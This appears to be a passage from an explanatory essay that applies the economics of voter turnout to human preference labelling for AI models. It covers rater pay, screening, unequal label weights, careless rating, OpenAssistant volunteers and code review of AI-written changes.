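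Fujiwara also looked for effects on policy. States with more of their voters in large municipalities got most of their machines in 1998, and the others caught up in 2002. Health budgets grew faster in the first group after 1998 and in the second after 2002, as expected if the machines affected spending. Fujiwara estimates that the switch raised the share of state budgets spent on health care, which matters most to poorer Brazilians, by 3.4 percentage points. The share of mothers without primary schooling who had at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 points, and the share of their babies with low birthweight fell by half a point. Fujiwara found no such improvement among more educated mothers.

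The machines may have affected fraud as well as the difficulty of voting. *Free or fair elections?*, a later paper on the same reform, reports that they prevented people from adding votes to the tally sheets after the polls closed, but made it more attractive to vote illegally more than once. Fujiwara found little evidence that fraud explained the results. The larger gain in places with high illiteracy also suggests that easier voting was an important part of the explanation.

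### Australia: a penalty for staying home

Berry and colleagues also simulated US House elections in which every registered voter took part, and found that Republicans would have won 76 seats in 2018 instead of 200. They advise caution because turnout in the data never comes close to 100% and candidates would presumably campaign differently if everyone voted. Australia provides evidence from a real increase in turnout.

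Compulsory voting adds a penalty, F, for staying home, so a person votes if pB − C + D + F > 0. It doesn't lower the cost of voting, C, but it brings in people whom that cost would otherwise have kept away. The change in the election result is a rough measure of how much uneven turnout had skewed it before.

Australian states began using compulsory voting at different times, from 1915 in Queensland to the 1940s in South Australia. In *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout*, Anthony Fowler (2013) compared changes in turnout and results between states that had adopted the rule and states that had not yet adopted it. Compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 percentage points and increased the Labor Party's share of votes and seats by 7 to 10 points. Before the change, wealthier Australians had voted much more often than working-class ones.

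The formula gives a shift of 7 to 10 points only if the new voters differed greatly from the old ones. If turnout rose from 67% to 91%, for example, newcomers would make up 26% of all voters and would have to be 27 to 38 points more likely to vote Labor than existing voters. That is possible in a country where class strongly affected both turnout and party choice. Some of the gain may also have come from parties changing their programmes or campaigns to suit a larger electorate. The comparison covers only six states, so a political change that coincided with the new rule in one or two of them could affect the estimate.

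*Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy?* reports a similar effect in Switzerland, where a law that punished people for not voting raised support for left-wing positions in referendums by as much as 20 percentage points. Referendum voters decide on the policy itself, so a change in candidates cannot explain that result.

### Rain: a cost that may change minds

The formula assumes that a cost affects who votes but not how they vote, which research on rain suggests may not always be true. Gomez, Hansford and Krause (2007), in *The Republicans Should Pray for Rain*, combined results from 14 US presidential elections with records from over 22,000 weather stations. For each inch of rain above normal, turnout in a county fell by about 0.9%, according to History News Network, and the Republican candidate gained 2.5 percentage points, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *George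 Bush and the Rain God*. Gomez and colleagues attributed the gain largely to occasional voters, who lean Democratic and are the most likely to stay home in bad weather.

The drop in turnout is too small to explain the whole reported Republican gain. Suppose 55 of every 100 adults usually vote and they split evenly between the parties. Even if turnout fell by a full 0.9 percentage points and every lost voter was a Democrat, the Republican share would rise only from 50% to 50.8%, about a third of the reported gain.

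Horiuchi and Kang (2018), in *Why the Republican Party should pray for rain this November*, likewise argue that turnout cannot account for the whole Republican advantage on rainy election days. They estimate that at least 1% of voting-age adults switched from the Democrat to the Republican on those days. A switch changes the margin between the parties by twice as much as a lost vote, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. Horiuchi told Valley News that rain puts people in a bad mood, which makes them avoid risk and prefer the more conservative candidate.

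This explanation is still a conjecture. As Horiuchi and Kang acknowledge, they had only aggregate results and did not test whether any individual's choice changed with the weather. The totals would look the same if some Democrats stayed home and an equal number of Republicans voted who otherwise would not have, perhaps because rain had stopped their outdoor work.

Grimmer and Hersh think ordinary election laws are unlikely to change which party people choose, and it is hard to imagine a new registration deadline doing so. Rain could, because people experience it shortly before they choose. Similarly, a long, tedious rating task could affect the judgements of the people who complete it as well as reduce their number. Comparing the raters who finished with those who gave up would reveal only the second effect.

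### When a cost changes a result

In Louisiana around 1900, all three factors in the arithmetic were large. The state's 1898 constitution imposed poll taxes and residency requirements but exempted White men through a "grandfather clause". Between 1896 and 1900, registration in the median parish fell from 88% to 1% among Black men and from 85% to 57% among White men. Grimmer and Hersh imagine an election there in which all Black voters support one candidate and all White voters the other. The candidate preferred by Black voters wins with 55% under the 1896 figures, but loses to the other candidate, who gets more than 98%, under the 1900 figures.

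A modern election law would need an unusually large effect on turnout to move a statewide result by even one point. If half of all eligible voters take part and everyone outside the affected group splits evenly between the parties, a rule that affects 2.5% of the electorate would have to cut that group's turnout by 40 points, even if all its members were Democrats. If the group made up a quarter of the electorate, a cut of about 5 points would be enough. But few groups that large vote so uniformly, and rules rarely deter only one party's supporters.

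Whether the winner changes also depends on how close the result would otherwise have been. Among contested US elections decided by less than 10 points, only about one in ten has a margin below one point. Recounts are a special case because everyone already knows the result is nearly tied. A decision about a few hundred disputed ballots can then determine the winner, as in Florida in 2000.

The last condition is low overall participation. Because T is in the formula's denominator, the same number of lost votes matters more when fewer people vote. If overall participation in the hypothetical state were 5% instead of 50%, losing 1,200 voters would reduce the Democratic share by 0.22 points instead of 0.02. If the affected group had also started at 5%, it would have lost more than half of its participants. Such large relative differences between groups are uncommon in general elections, where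 most people in most groups vote. They arise much more easily when hardly anyone takes part, as when few users of a chatbot rate its answers.

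## Anthropic's 2022 rater pool: what pay changes

Few of a chatbot's users rate its answers, so developers who want many preference labels usually hire people to provide them. Pay can compensate raters for their time and effort, but it does not give them equal influence. Anthropic described one of its early rater pools in enough detail to work out how unequal that influence was.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its labels. Raters chatted with a model about any task they liked. At each turn the model gave two answers, the rater chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate task, red-teaming, raters tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of the two. The project collected about 118,000 labels for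 helpfulness and 44,000 from red-teaming.

### About 30 raters with unequal weight

The researchers began on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, which pays by the task. They invited US-based workers with a "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a strong record. About 20 of these workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept regular raters based on how sophisticated and varied they judged the conversations to be. They also hired people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace where it is easy to pay by the hour.

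In this way, Anthropic built up a group of about 30 regular raters, roughly half from each marketplace. The Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons. Bai and colleagues say this was because Turk workers tended to take on more of the available work and because payment by the task encouraged quicker conversations, but they do not estimate how much each reason contributed. The two effects multiply, so someone who worked twice as many hours at twice the speed would produce four times as many labels.

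If each half had exactly 15 people, the average label weight, meaning the share of all labels that one rater supplies, was as follows.

| | Mechanical Turk | Upwork |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 15 | 15 |
| Share of the group's weekly labels | 80–85% | 15–20% |
| Average label weight per rater | 5.3–5.7% | 1.0–1.3% |

On average, a Turk worker therefore had about four to six times the weight of an Upwork worker. The exact ratio depends on what "roughly half" means, and with a split of 16 people to 14, it could be anywhere from 3.5 to 6.5. Individual raters may have differed much more.

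Every voter in an election has the same weight, so a group can lose influence only if some of its members don't vote. In Los Angeles County in 2003, a new polling place reduced turnout by less than two percentage points. In Anthropic's pool, everyone took part, but half the people supplied at least 80% of the labels.

Counting labels instead of people shifts the overall result by the gap between a group's share of the labels and its share of the people, multiplied by the difference in opinion between the groups. Suppose 40% of Turk workers' labels and 60% of Upwork workers' labels favored a certain style of answer. Overall support for that style would be 50% if each rater counted equally, but 43 to 44% if each label did. Nothing in Bai and colleagues' account of the pool shows that the two groups judged answers differently, so the size of any real skew is unknown.

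The published demographics don't settle this either, because they count people, not labels. Of the 28 regular raters who answered a survey, 19 were White, 20 had at least a college degree, and none was 55 or older. A second, larger group of Turk workers mostly did red-teaming, on a less regular schedule. Of the 115 who answered, 18 were 55 or older. Choosing prolific raters who wrote sophisticated conversations may have made the regular group younger and more educated, but half of the regular raters came from Upwork, which could also explain the difference.

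### Rater pools since 2022

Developers have disclosed less about who their raters are since 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, quotes Anthropic's statement that raters for Claude 3 choose preferred answers, score answers against set criteria and look for safety weaknesses. Anthropic's similar statement for Claude 4 omits the number of raters and how many labels each one supplies, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation above for a current model.

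The same is true across the industry. Lambert reports in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, usually through specialised vendors. As of 2026, no openly released model came with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

Some of these raters need expert knowledge. According to Lambert, developers have to book work in mathematical reasoning and coding weeks ahead because vendors have too few suitable people. Much of the human effort now goes into writing prompts and into tasks that are hard for the best models. In these areas, a shortage of skilled people may limit participation more than the inconvenience of rating does. Little is publicly known about how many expert raters there are or how many labels each one provides.

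AI models also produce many labels, which is much cheaper than hiring people, though the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. In one version of this method, called Constitutional AI, the developer writes a set of principles and a language model judges which answer follows them better. The model doesn't have to fit labelling around work or travel, so unequal participation costs don't arise when it labels answers. They can still arise earlier, when people write or choose the principles.

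### The paid rater's decision

A person will accept rating work if

w − e > u,

where w is the pay for an hour, e is the effort and inconvenience expressed in money, and u is the value of the best alternative use of that hour. Together, e and u make up the participation cost C in the voting inequality. Interest in the work or a wish to improve the technology could count too, as the duty term D does for voters.

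In a hypothetical example, three people are offered a job that pays $15 an hour. A student with free evenings would want $4 an hour to make up for the effort and could earn $8 elsewhere, so any wage above $12 is enough. A parent could also earn $8 elsewhere but would want $10 for the inconvenience because they have to arrange childcare, so they need more than $18. A nurse finds the work as easy as the student does but could earn $35 on an extra shift, so they need more than $39. At $15, only the student accepts. Raising the wage to $20 makes up for the parent's inconvenience, so the parent accepts too, but the nurse still declines.

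Pay can remove an obstacle that keeps unpaid volunteers away, but a single wage selects people who could earn little elsewhere. This skews the labels if what people could earn elsewhere is related to their opinions. Suppose half of a population could earn $10 an hour elsewhere, half could earn $30, and everyone wants another $4 an hour to make up for the effort of labeling. If 60% of the first half and 40% of the second prefer answer X, a job paying $15 will attract only the first half, and the labels will show 60% support for X instead of the true 50%. Raising the wage to $25 might persuade the same people to work longer hours, but it would not change the result, because the other half would join only for more than $34.

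Payment by the task can also select for raters who are already fast, besides encouraging everyone to hurry. If each comparison pays $1, a rater who needs three minutes earns $20 an hour and one who needs six minutes earns $10. The slower rater may quit, even if both could earn the same elsewhere. Anthropic tried to pay all its raters well above California's minimum wage, and it raised the rate per task when a slower model made conversations take longer. These measures protected average earnings, but faster raters still earned more per hour.

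A uniform international wage attracts people unevenly across countries, because $15 an hour is high pay in some places and low pay in others. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) set pay by local labour costs for a test of reward models, which makes the offer about equally attractive in every country. Within each country, the offer will still appeal most to people who would otherwise earn little.

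### Who is allowed to rate

People who are not eligible cannot take part at any wage. Recruitment and screening rules therefore work like the rules on who may register to vote, except that the project's organizers write them. Even if every eligible person took part, the total could still be wrong by the full difference between the eligible group and the target population.

These rules can be narrow. *SocialPersona* (2026), a test of how well AI models personalise their answers, recruited only students at the researchers' own institution and paid them 50 yuan an hour, more than students there typically earn. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of labelling with AI assistance, recruited people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for paid research. They had to live in the United States or Britain, speak English as a first language, have attended college and have an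 approval rating of at least 95% for past work. Both were academic projects, and neither shows what rules AI companies use.

In 2022, Anthropic limited its rater pool to the United States, at least for Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers had tried the platform's general and international workforce and found the quality considerably lower, though they relied on spot-checks rather than a systematic comparison. When someone asked the model whether two men should be allowed to marry, it answered with US law and US public opinion. Bai and colleagues thought this was probably because US-based raters had trained it in English.

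Screening can also select for opinion directly. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, cites OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, whose researchers compared applicants' answers with their own and treated agreement below 75% as a reason to reject someone. Such a test removes careless people, but it also removes careful people who disagree with the researchers. This makes participation related to opinion by design, and higher pay would not correct it.

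### Pay that depends on check questions

Pay may give raters little reason to work carefully once they have accepted the job. Raters paid by the hour earn the same for a random click as for a considered choice, and raters paid by the task can earn more per hour by clicking randomly because it is quicker. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another for effort it cannot observe.

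Two papers apply this theory to preference labels. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a system in which the company mixes in questions whose answers it already knows. Raters receive a basic wage, plus a bonus if they do well enough on these "golden questions". *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also studies a check that needs no known answers. The company shows a rater some pairs twice and counts how often the two choices agree.

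In the second paper's model, a rater considers some share of the pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. Random picks agree half the time. Suppose that careful choices agree 95% of the time and that the company pays a bonus for agreement on at least 86% of the repeated pairs, which is the rate expected from a rater who is careful on 80% of them. The chance of earning the bonus is approximately as follows.

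| Share of pairs considered carefully | With 100 repeated pairs | With 1,000 repeated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57% | 52% |
| 85% | 81% | 99% |
| 90% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 99% | Almost 100% |

With 100 repeated pairs, a rater who is careful on 90% of pairs instead of 80% raises their chance of a bonus by 38 percentage points, which is a strong incentive. With 1,000, being careful on 85% is enough, and further effort earns almost nothing. Both papers find that a rater who understands the system will reduce their effort towards the pass mark as the checks become more accurate. The company can raise the mark in response, but it has to allow for this behaviour.

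The company's loss from being unable to observe effort therefore falls slowly as it adds checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that with a bonus system the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks, so going from 100 checks to 1,000 would cut it to about a quarter. If pay instead rises steadily with the score, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the same increase would cut it to a tenth. These results don't show how large the loss is to begin with.

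The choice of check also affects who earns the bonus. A company could ask an expert to label some of the same pairs and pay raters for agreeing. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, a rater would choose X 80% of the time and the expert would choose it 20% of the time. If both answer carefully, they will agree on only 32% of those pairs, while someone clicking at random would agree with the expert on 50%. Paying for agreement can therefore penalise honest raters with minority views more than careless raters. Even when opinions are similar, expert checks need a lot of data because many pairs are nearly toss-ups. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that on three of four datasets, telling careful raters from careless ones would take roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per rater, even under optimistic assumptions.

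Repeated pairs avoid this problem because they compare raters only with themselves. But the model assumes that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent without reading either one.

Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend choosing golden questions with nearly certain answers, which also reduces the penalty for dissent. They tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs, two of which were checks, and earned a bonus of half the basic payment for getting both checks right. For half of the people, the checks were ordinary-looking pairs with clear answers. For the other half, the same pairs contained an explicit instruction to select a particular answer.

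When the checks looked like ordinary questions, people who passed were right on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. When the checks gave explicit instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%, so the ordinary-looking checks were somewhat better at identifying careful raters. Everyone was offered the bonus, so the experiment does not show that it made anyone more careful. All the pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about questions on which careful people disagree.

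### Word preferences among raters in the Global South

Some writers have suggested that AI models use words such as "delve" so often partly because companies hire raters in poorer countries. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested part of this idea. They asked two versions of Meta's Llama model, one from before and one from after training on human preferences, to continue thousands of medical abstracts. The later version used certain words far more often. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words.

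The researchers then recruited 400 people in countries of the Global South where English is official or widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. About 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Each person chose between pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained more of the words that the later model favored. Participants chose the abstract with more of those words 52.4% of the time.

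In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of only about 0.1. The difference may also be due to chance. Juzek and Ward's main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although the same people rated many pairs. Their second analysis allows for this, and its margin of error runs from about 49% to 55%, which includes 50%, or no preference. The researchers also had to exclude nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks.

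The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether raters in the United States or Britain, or ordinary users, would have chosen differently. Juzek and Ward leave open whether the preference comes from the raters' age, location or dialect, or from the task itself, since anyone skimming an unfamiliar abstract might take certain words as a sign of quality. The study is therefore not evidence that hiring in the Global South skews a model's vocabulary. Giving the same pairs to people elsewhere at similar pay would test this directly.

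### When an unrepresentative pool is a fault

Most users of an AI model are unlike the people who rate its outputs. Whether that is a fault depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model should behave. The examples in the table are Coyne's.

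| Role of the raters | Example | Is an unrepresentative pool a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | No |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | Only if relevant knowledge is missing |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat certain words from a popular song? | Yes |
| Authority as representatives | Should the model take a position on a political controversy? | Yes |

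InstructGPT is a clear case of the first role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and the 75% agreement test suits that aim. Raters who have copied the designers accurately have not made a mistake if the public disagrees with them. Coyne argues that companies have some right to decide how their products speak, and that this role keeps responsibility clearly with them. The objection is that a few designers then decide matters that affect everyone. This is a serious objection for a model with a very large number of users, but a more varied set of raters following the same instructions would not answer it, because it concerns who should decide. If the designers want their model to follow public opinion, however, the raters have to reflect the public to carry out the designers' wishes.

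When labels are used as evidence about facts, the pool should include people with the relevant knowledge, whatever its demographic make-up. Pharmacists' answers should count for more than other people's on a question about doses. Variety can still matter, because people in different situations notice different harms, and a pool without any disabled raters might miss some that affect disabled users. But a group's share of the labels doesn't need to match its share of the population, as long as it has enough raters to reveal these harms.

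When labels are evidence about a community's views, the pool works like an opinion survey, and the skew formula applies fully. Both the choice of raters and the unequal weights of their labels can make the result wrong. One objection is that a small group might know the community well enough to predict its views. Coyne accepts this possibility but treats a representative pool as the normal method. The objection is reasonable only if someone has checked the group's predictions against a proper sample of the community, and a company with such a sample could often use it directly.

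The authority role has the strictest requirements. In this role the raters act as a kind of small legislature, and Coyne argues that their decisions can bind the developer only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to accept the result. A fourfold difference in label weight would then be a fault even if it never changed an outcome, just as giving some voters four ballots would be wrong even in an election that was not close.

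Coyne considers three objections to this role. The first is that "authority" may seem too grand a word for paid work at a screen, but it means only that the raters' decision gives the developer a reason to act, even if the developer disagrees. The second is that raters usually judge whether a response is harmful or helpful, which looks like giving evidence rather than making a decision. In hard cases, however, there may be no correct answer, and asking people which response they prefer can be a way of letting them decide. The third is that raters answer to the company that hired them. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and leave them to make decisions.

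This reply shows that a company could give raters authority, but ordinary rating work lacks the protections that make such agencies independent. A company that can drop raters at any time, or pay them for matching its own answers, still has control. Choosing raters at random would not be enough to give them authority either. A good opinion poll also uses a random sample, and nobody thinks its respondents have the right to make policy.

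Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 pool in the evidence role. The researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", and did not screen people for agreement. But they also discussed difficult cases with the regular raters in a shared chat, which mixed some of the company's judgement into the evidence.

That project tested whether the training method worked, and about 30 raters with unequal weights could be enough for that. But they were a poor basis for claims about what people in general want. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that their reward model's predictions should hold for other people only if the raters represented them well.

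A single model may need raters in all of these roles, so Coyne recommends separate pools and instructions for different kinds of question. Designers could set the tone, specialists could check the facts, and a representative sample could judge what is offensive. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh the pools' labels when they conflict. But separate pools would make it harder for a company to choose raters who agree with it and present the result as the public's preference.

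## OpenAssistant and code review: effort and the size of the task

Hired raters mostly do the tasks that a company gives them. Volunteers can choose among tasks, so the effort each task takes can affect what a project collects. One example is OpenAssistant, a 2023 project in which volunteers created open training data for a chatbot. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote messages in 35 languages and supplied 461,292 quality ratings.

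A few of the OpenAssistant volunteers did much of the work. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data probably overrepresent the values and interests of these "power users". Of the 270 volunteers who answered a survey, 89% were male, and the median age was 26. The organisers advertised the survey on the project's chat server, so it mostly reached people already active there.

Who took part depended on who had heard of the project, as well as on the effort required. Most messages were in English or Spanish. The project grew out of an English-speaking community of programmers, and well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicised it.

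### Choosing among tasks

The volunteers built conversation trees, each starting with an opening prompt. Some volunteers wrote replies as the assistant, others continued the conversation as the user, and the tree branched wherever a message had several replies. Volunteers also checked messages for spam and quality, and ranked competing replies.

OpenAssistant volunteers could pick a type of task or accept a random one, with the most needed types coming up more often. Writing an opening prompt was especially popular. Replying as the assistant took more work and often required research, so the organisers awarded extra points for it. The points counted towards public leaderboards, and a reply earned more if other volunteers ranked it highly. Many volunteers nevertheless said they enjoyed replying as the assistant most. In terms of the voting inequality, a task can have both a high participation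 cost, C, and a high private benefit, D, so the amount of work it takes is an imperfect guide to how many people will do it.

Of the 66,497 trees in the data, 52,159 (78%) consist of a single prompt, and only 10,968 (16%) are complete. The organisers limited how many trees could grow at once, so these figures don't by themselves show that volunteers did the easy part and avoided the rest. New prompts entered a lottery, and volunteers could reply only to the prompts that were drawn. Under the published settings, no more than 100 trees could be active at a time.

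Completing a tree also takes many more tasks than starting one. The published settings required nine messages per tree and three reviews of each message. Each prompt therefore needed at least 35 further tasks (eight messages and 27 reviews), plus the rankings. Volunteers completed about 625,000 tasks. At 36 tasks per tree, that was enough for only about 17,000 complete trees, even if nobody had written a surplus prompt.

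These figures are approximate because the organisers changed the settings during the project. The published settings stopped requests for new prompts in a language once 1,000 were waiting. Across 35 languages, that would allow about 35,000 waiting prompts, far fewer than there actually were, so the limit was probably looser or absent earlier on. The large surplus of prompts suggests that people preferred the quicker task, but the number of single-prompt trees cannot show how strong that preference was.

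The system also stopped a conversation if more than 25 volunteers declined to reply to a message in it. This rule saves volunteers' time when a prompt is bad, but it can remove good but difficult prompts too.

### Skimming and the recorded preference

A rater who faces a long answer or a large code change can read it, skim it or skip it. Skipping changes which tasks people judge. When raters skim, their judgement itself changes, but the preference label doesn't show that they skimmed.

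Suppose that careful raters would choose answer X over answer Y with probability q, but a fraction e of all judgements are careless. If careless raters choose at random, half of their labels favor X. The recorded share for X is then

(1 − e)q + e/2.

With q = 0.8, the recorded share is 77% if a tenth of the judgements are careless and 65% if half are. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference between the answers falls from 1.39 with no carelessness to 0.62 when half of the judgements are careless, so the reward model would learn a clear preference as a mild one.

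If everyone is equally careless, random choices shrink the majority but cannot reverse it. They can reverse it when one group finds careful reading harder than another does, perhaps because its members are working in a second language. Suppose groups A and B supply equal numbers of labels, and 80% of A and 30% of B prefer X, so X's true share is 55%. If half of A's judgements and a tenth of B's are random, the recorded shares are 65% and 32%, which average 48.5%. X loses its majority although both groups took part equally and every label had the same weight.

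Careless raters may also follow a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer. If they always choose the longer answer, the e/2 in the formula becomes e when X is longer and zero when X is shorter.

| Careless judgements | Careless raters choose at random | They choose the longer answer, and X is longer | They choose the longer answer, and X is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
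| 10% | 77% | 82% | 72% |
| 50% | 65% | 90% | 40% |

In the last column, X loses its majority once more than 37.5% of judgements are careless. A reward model can also learn the raters' shortcut. If hurried raters pick the longer answer, the reward model will score longer answers higher, and further training will produce longer answers.

The OpenAssistant organisers told volunteers not to rank replies by length, although the website showed a progress bar to encourage people to write longer ones. It is hard to tell whether raters use length as a shortcut, because a longer answer may be better. In a test on legal tasks, *JudgmentBench* (2026) estimated that about 66% of people's above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. This figure is not an estimate of bias, because the better answers in that test were usually longer, since good legal work often covers exceptions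 and details.

### How much raters read

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took 419 seconds to compare two long answers to a deliberately difficult question, a rate of fewer than nine pairs an hour. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the time rose by only 9%, to 455 seconds. Most of the time apparently went to reading the answers and deciding between them.

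The time a task takes differs greatly between people. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters read pairs of stories of about 500 words each and scored them on six qualities. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest rater to 418 for the slowest. Reading 1,000 words in 108 seconds requires a speed of more than 550 words a minute, even with no time spent on scoring. That looks like skimming, but time alone doesn't show whether a rater was careless. The researchers kept one unusually fast rater's answers because this person had professional training in rapid literary reading and worked at a steady pace.

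A more direct approach is to record which words people look at. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 prompts, each with two answers, from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data and blurred the text so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The researchers paid 300 people $3 each to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs of answers, and three people judged each pair.

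Raters were more likely to skip the later parts of an answer. De Langis and colleagues suggest that they were saving effort. That may sometimes be reasonable, since the opening of a bad answer can be enough to reject it, but raters could miss a serious error near the end of a good answer. Raters reread something in 54% of trials, most often the answer they eventually chose. Those who reread an answer agreed with other raters more often, while those who took longer agreed less often, probably because they were unsure.

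The mouse-tracking method makes reading more laborious than usual, which could encourage skipping. Eye tracking avoids that problem but requires people to come to a laboratory. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they judged answers from the OpenAssistant data, and found that the participants read preferred and rejected answers differently.

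Raters may also give up before they finish. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (Groen, Dalpiaz and colleagues, 2025) reports on paid tasks from 2019 in which people sorted reviews of mobile apps, ten items to a page. Of the 711 people who started, about half finished all five pages and 21% stopped after one. But the first page was also an entry test. Only 555 people passed it and the later quality checks, so many of those who stopped after one page had probably failed the test.

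The harder tasks did not have the lowest completion rates. When workers only had to say whether a sentence was useful to the app's developer, 32% finished all five pages, compared with 66% when they had to sort sentences into seven categories. The sorting task paid three cents an answer instead of two, which may have helped, and fewer people failed its test questions. All the tasks had the same number of pages, so the study cannot show whether longer tasks make more people quit.

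### Evidence from code review

Programmers also have to decide how closely to read each other's work, and the websites that host their projects keep public records of their reviews. To change a shared program, a programmer usually submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to one or more files. Reviewers can comment on it, ask for revisions or approve it, and someone then merges it into the program or closes it. AI agents now submit many pull requests, so code review is also a large source of human judgements about AI output.

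*Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed code reviewers at work and found that they tended to read smaller changes straight through. The largest change that anyone read this way had six files and 176 lines. They divided larger changes into chunks or read them in an order based on difficulty.

In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that each changed several files. With each additional file, the odds that a given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. If a file had a 20% chance of a comment, its chance in a pull request with ten more files would be about 9%.

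Total reviewing still grows with the size of the change. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of about 0.6 between the size of an AI-written change and the number of reviews and comments it received, including those from bots. The two results are compatible if larger changes get more comments in total but fewer per file.

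Fewer comments per file do not prove that reviewers skimmed, since large changes may contain many routine edits and reviewers may read a file without commenting. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 106 participants, cited by Rahman and colleagues, in which people were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. The pattern was much weaker in Rahman and colleagues' own data, where 56.7% of files in first position were involved in later bug fixes, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth position.

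Later bug fixes were least common for files from pull requests with about ten files, and more common for those from pull requests with two or three files or with more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. All of their results are associations, and the files in large and small changes may differ in ways unrelated to review.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that people were less likely to merge larger AI-written changes, even after accounting for which agent wrote them and how much reviewers engaged. The records do not show whether this is because larger changes contain more faults or because reviewers reject them to avoid the work of reading them.

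In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests. The share is this high partly because of which projects AI agents work in. In projects that had both AI-written and human-written changes, 29% of the AI-written changes and 35% of the human-written ones had no recorded review. About 30% of the changes in each group had at least one human reviewer.

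But about a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes in these projects were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on human-written changes. Someone may also have looked at a change without leaving a review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that, of the AI-written pull requests that were merged into a program, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of submission. Some of those merges were automatic, while others may have followed a quick look by the person who had asked for the change. Dao and colleagues found that changes merged within a minute had a median of 68 changed lines, compared with 104 for the rest.

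These studies suggest that people give less attention to each part of a larger task, but they do not show how large the effect is for preference labels. No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the length of AI answers and recorded both how much paid raters read and what they chose. De Langis and colleagues come closest, but they left out the longest tenth of their material and gave everyone roughly the same amount to read. Code reviewers also have different incentives from hired raters, because they may have to fix the program later if they miss a fault.

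### Having to answer without an opinion

Voters who have no opinion can stay home, and those who turn out can usually leave a contest on the ballot blank. But a paid rater often has to choose an answer to complete the task.

Survey researchers have studied this problem since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially unrelated answers when asked the same policy question at different times. He called such answers "non-attitudes". People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100.

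One rater saw the same greeting and the same polite reply three times and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical material differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, because the material gave no plausible basis for a preference, and attributed another 14 to opinions formed on the spot. For example, one rater scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the 25 out of 44 does not show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

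Forced answers have the same effect in the carelessness formula as random clicks. Suppose 60 of 100 raters have an opinion, and 80% of those prefer X. If the other 40 can abstain, the recorded share for X is 80%. If they must choose and do so at random, it is 68%. Neither percentage shows that only 48 of the 100 raters prefer X. In an election, turnout at least shows how many people didn't vote. A "no preference" button would give similar information if the developer kept those answers.

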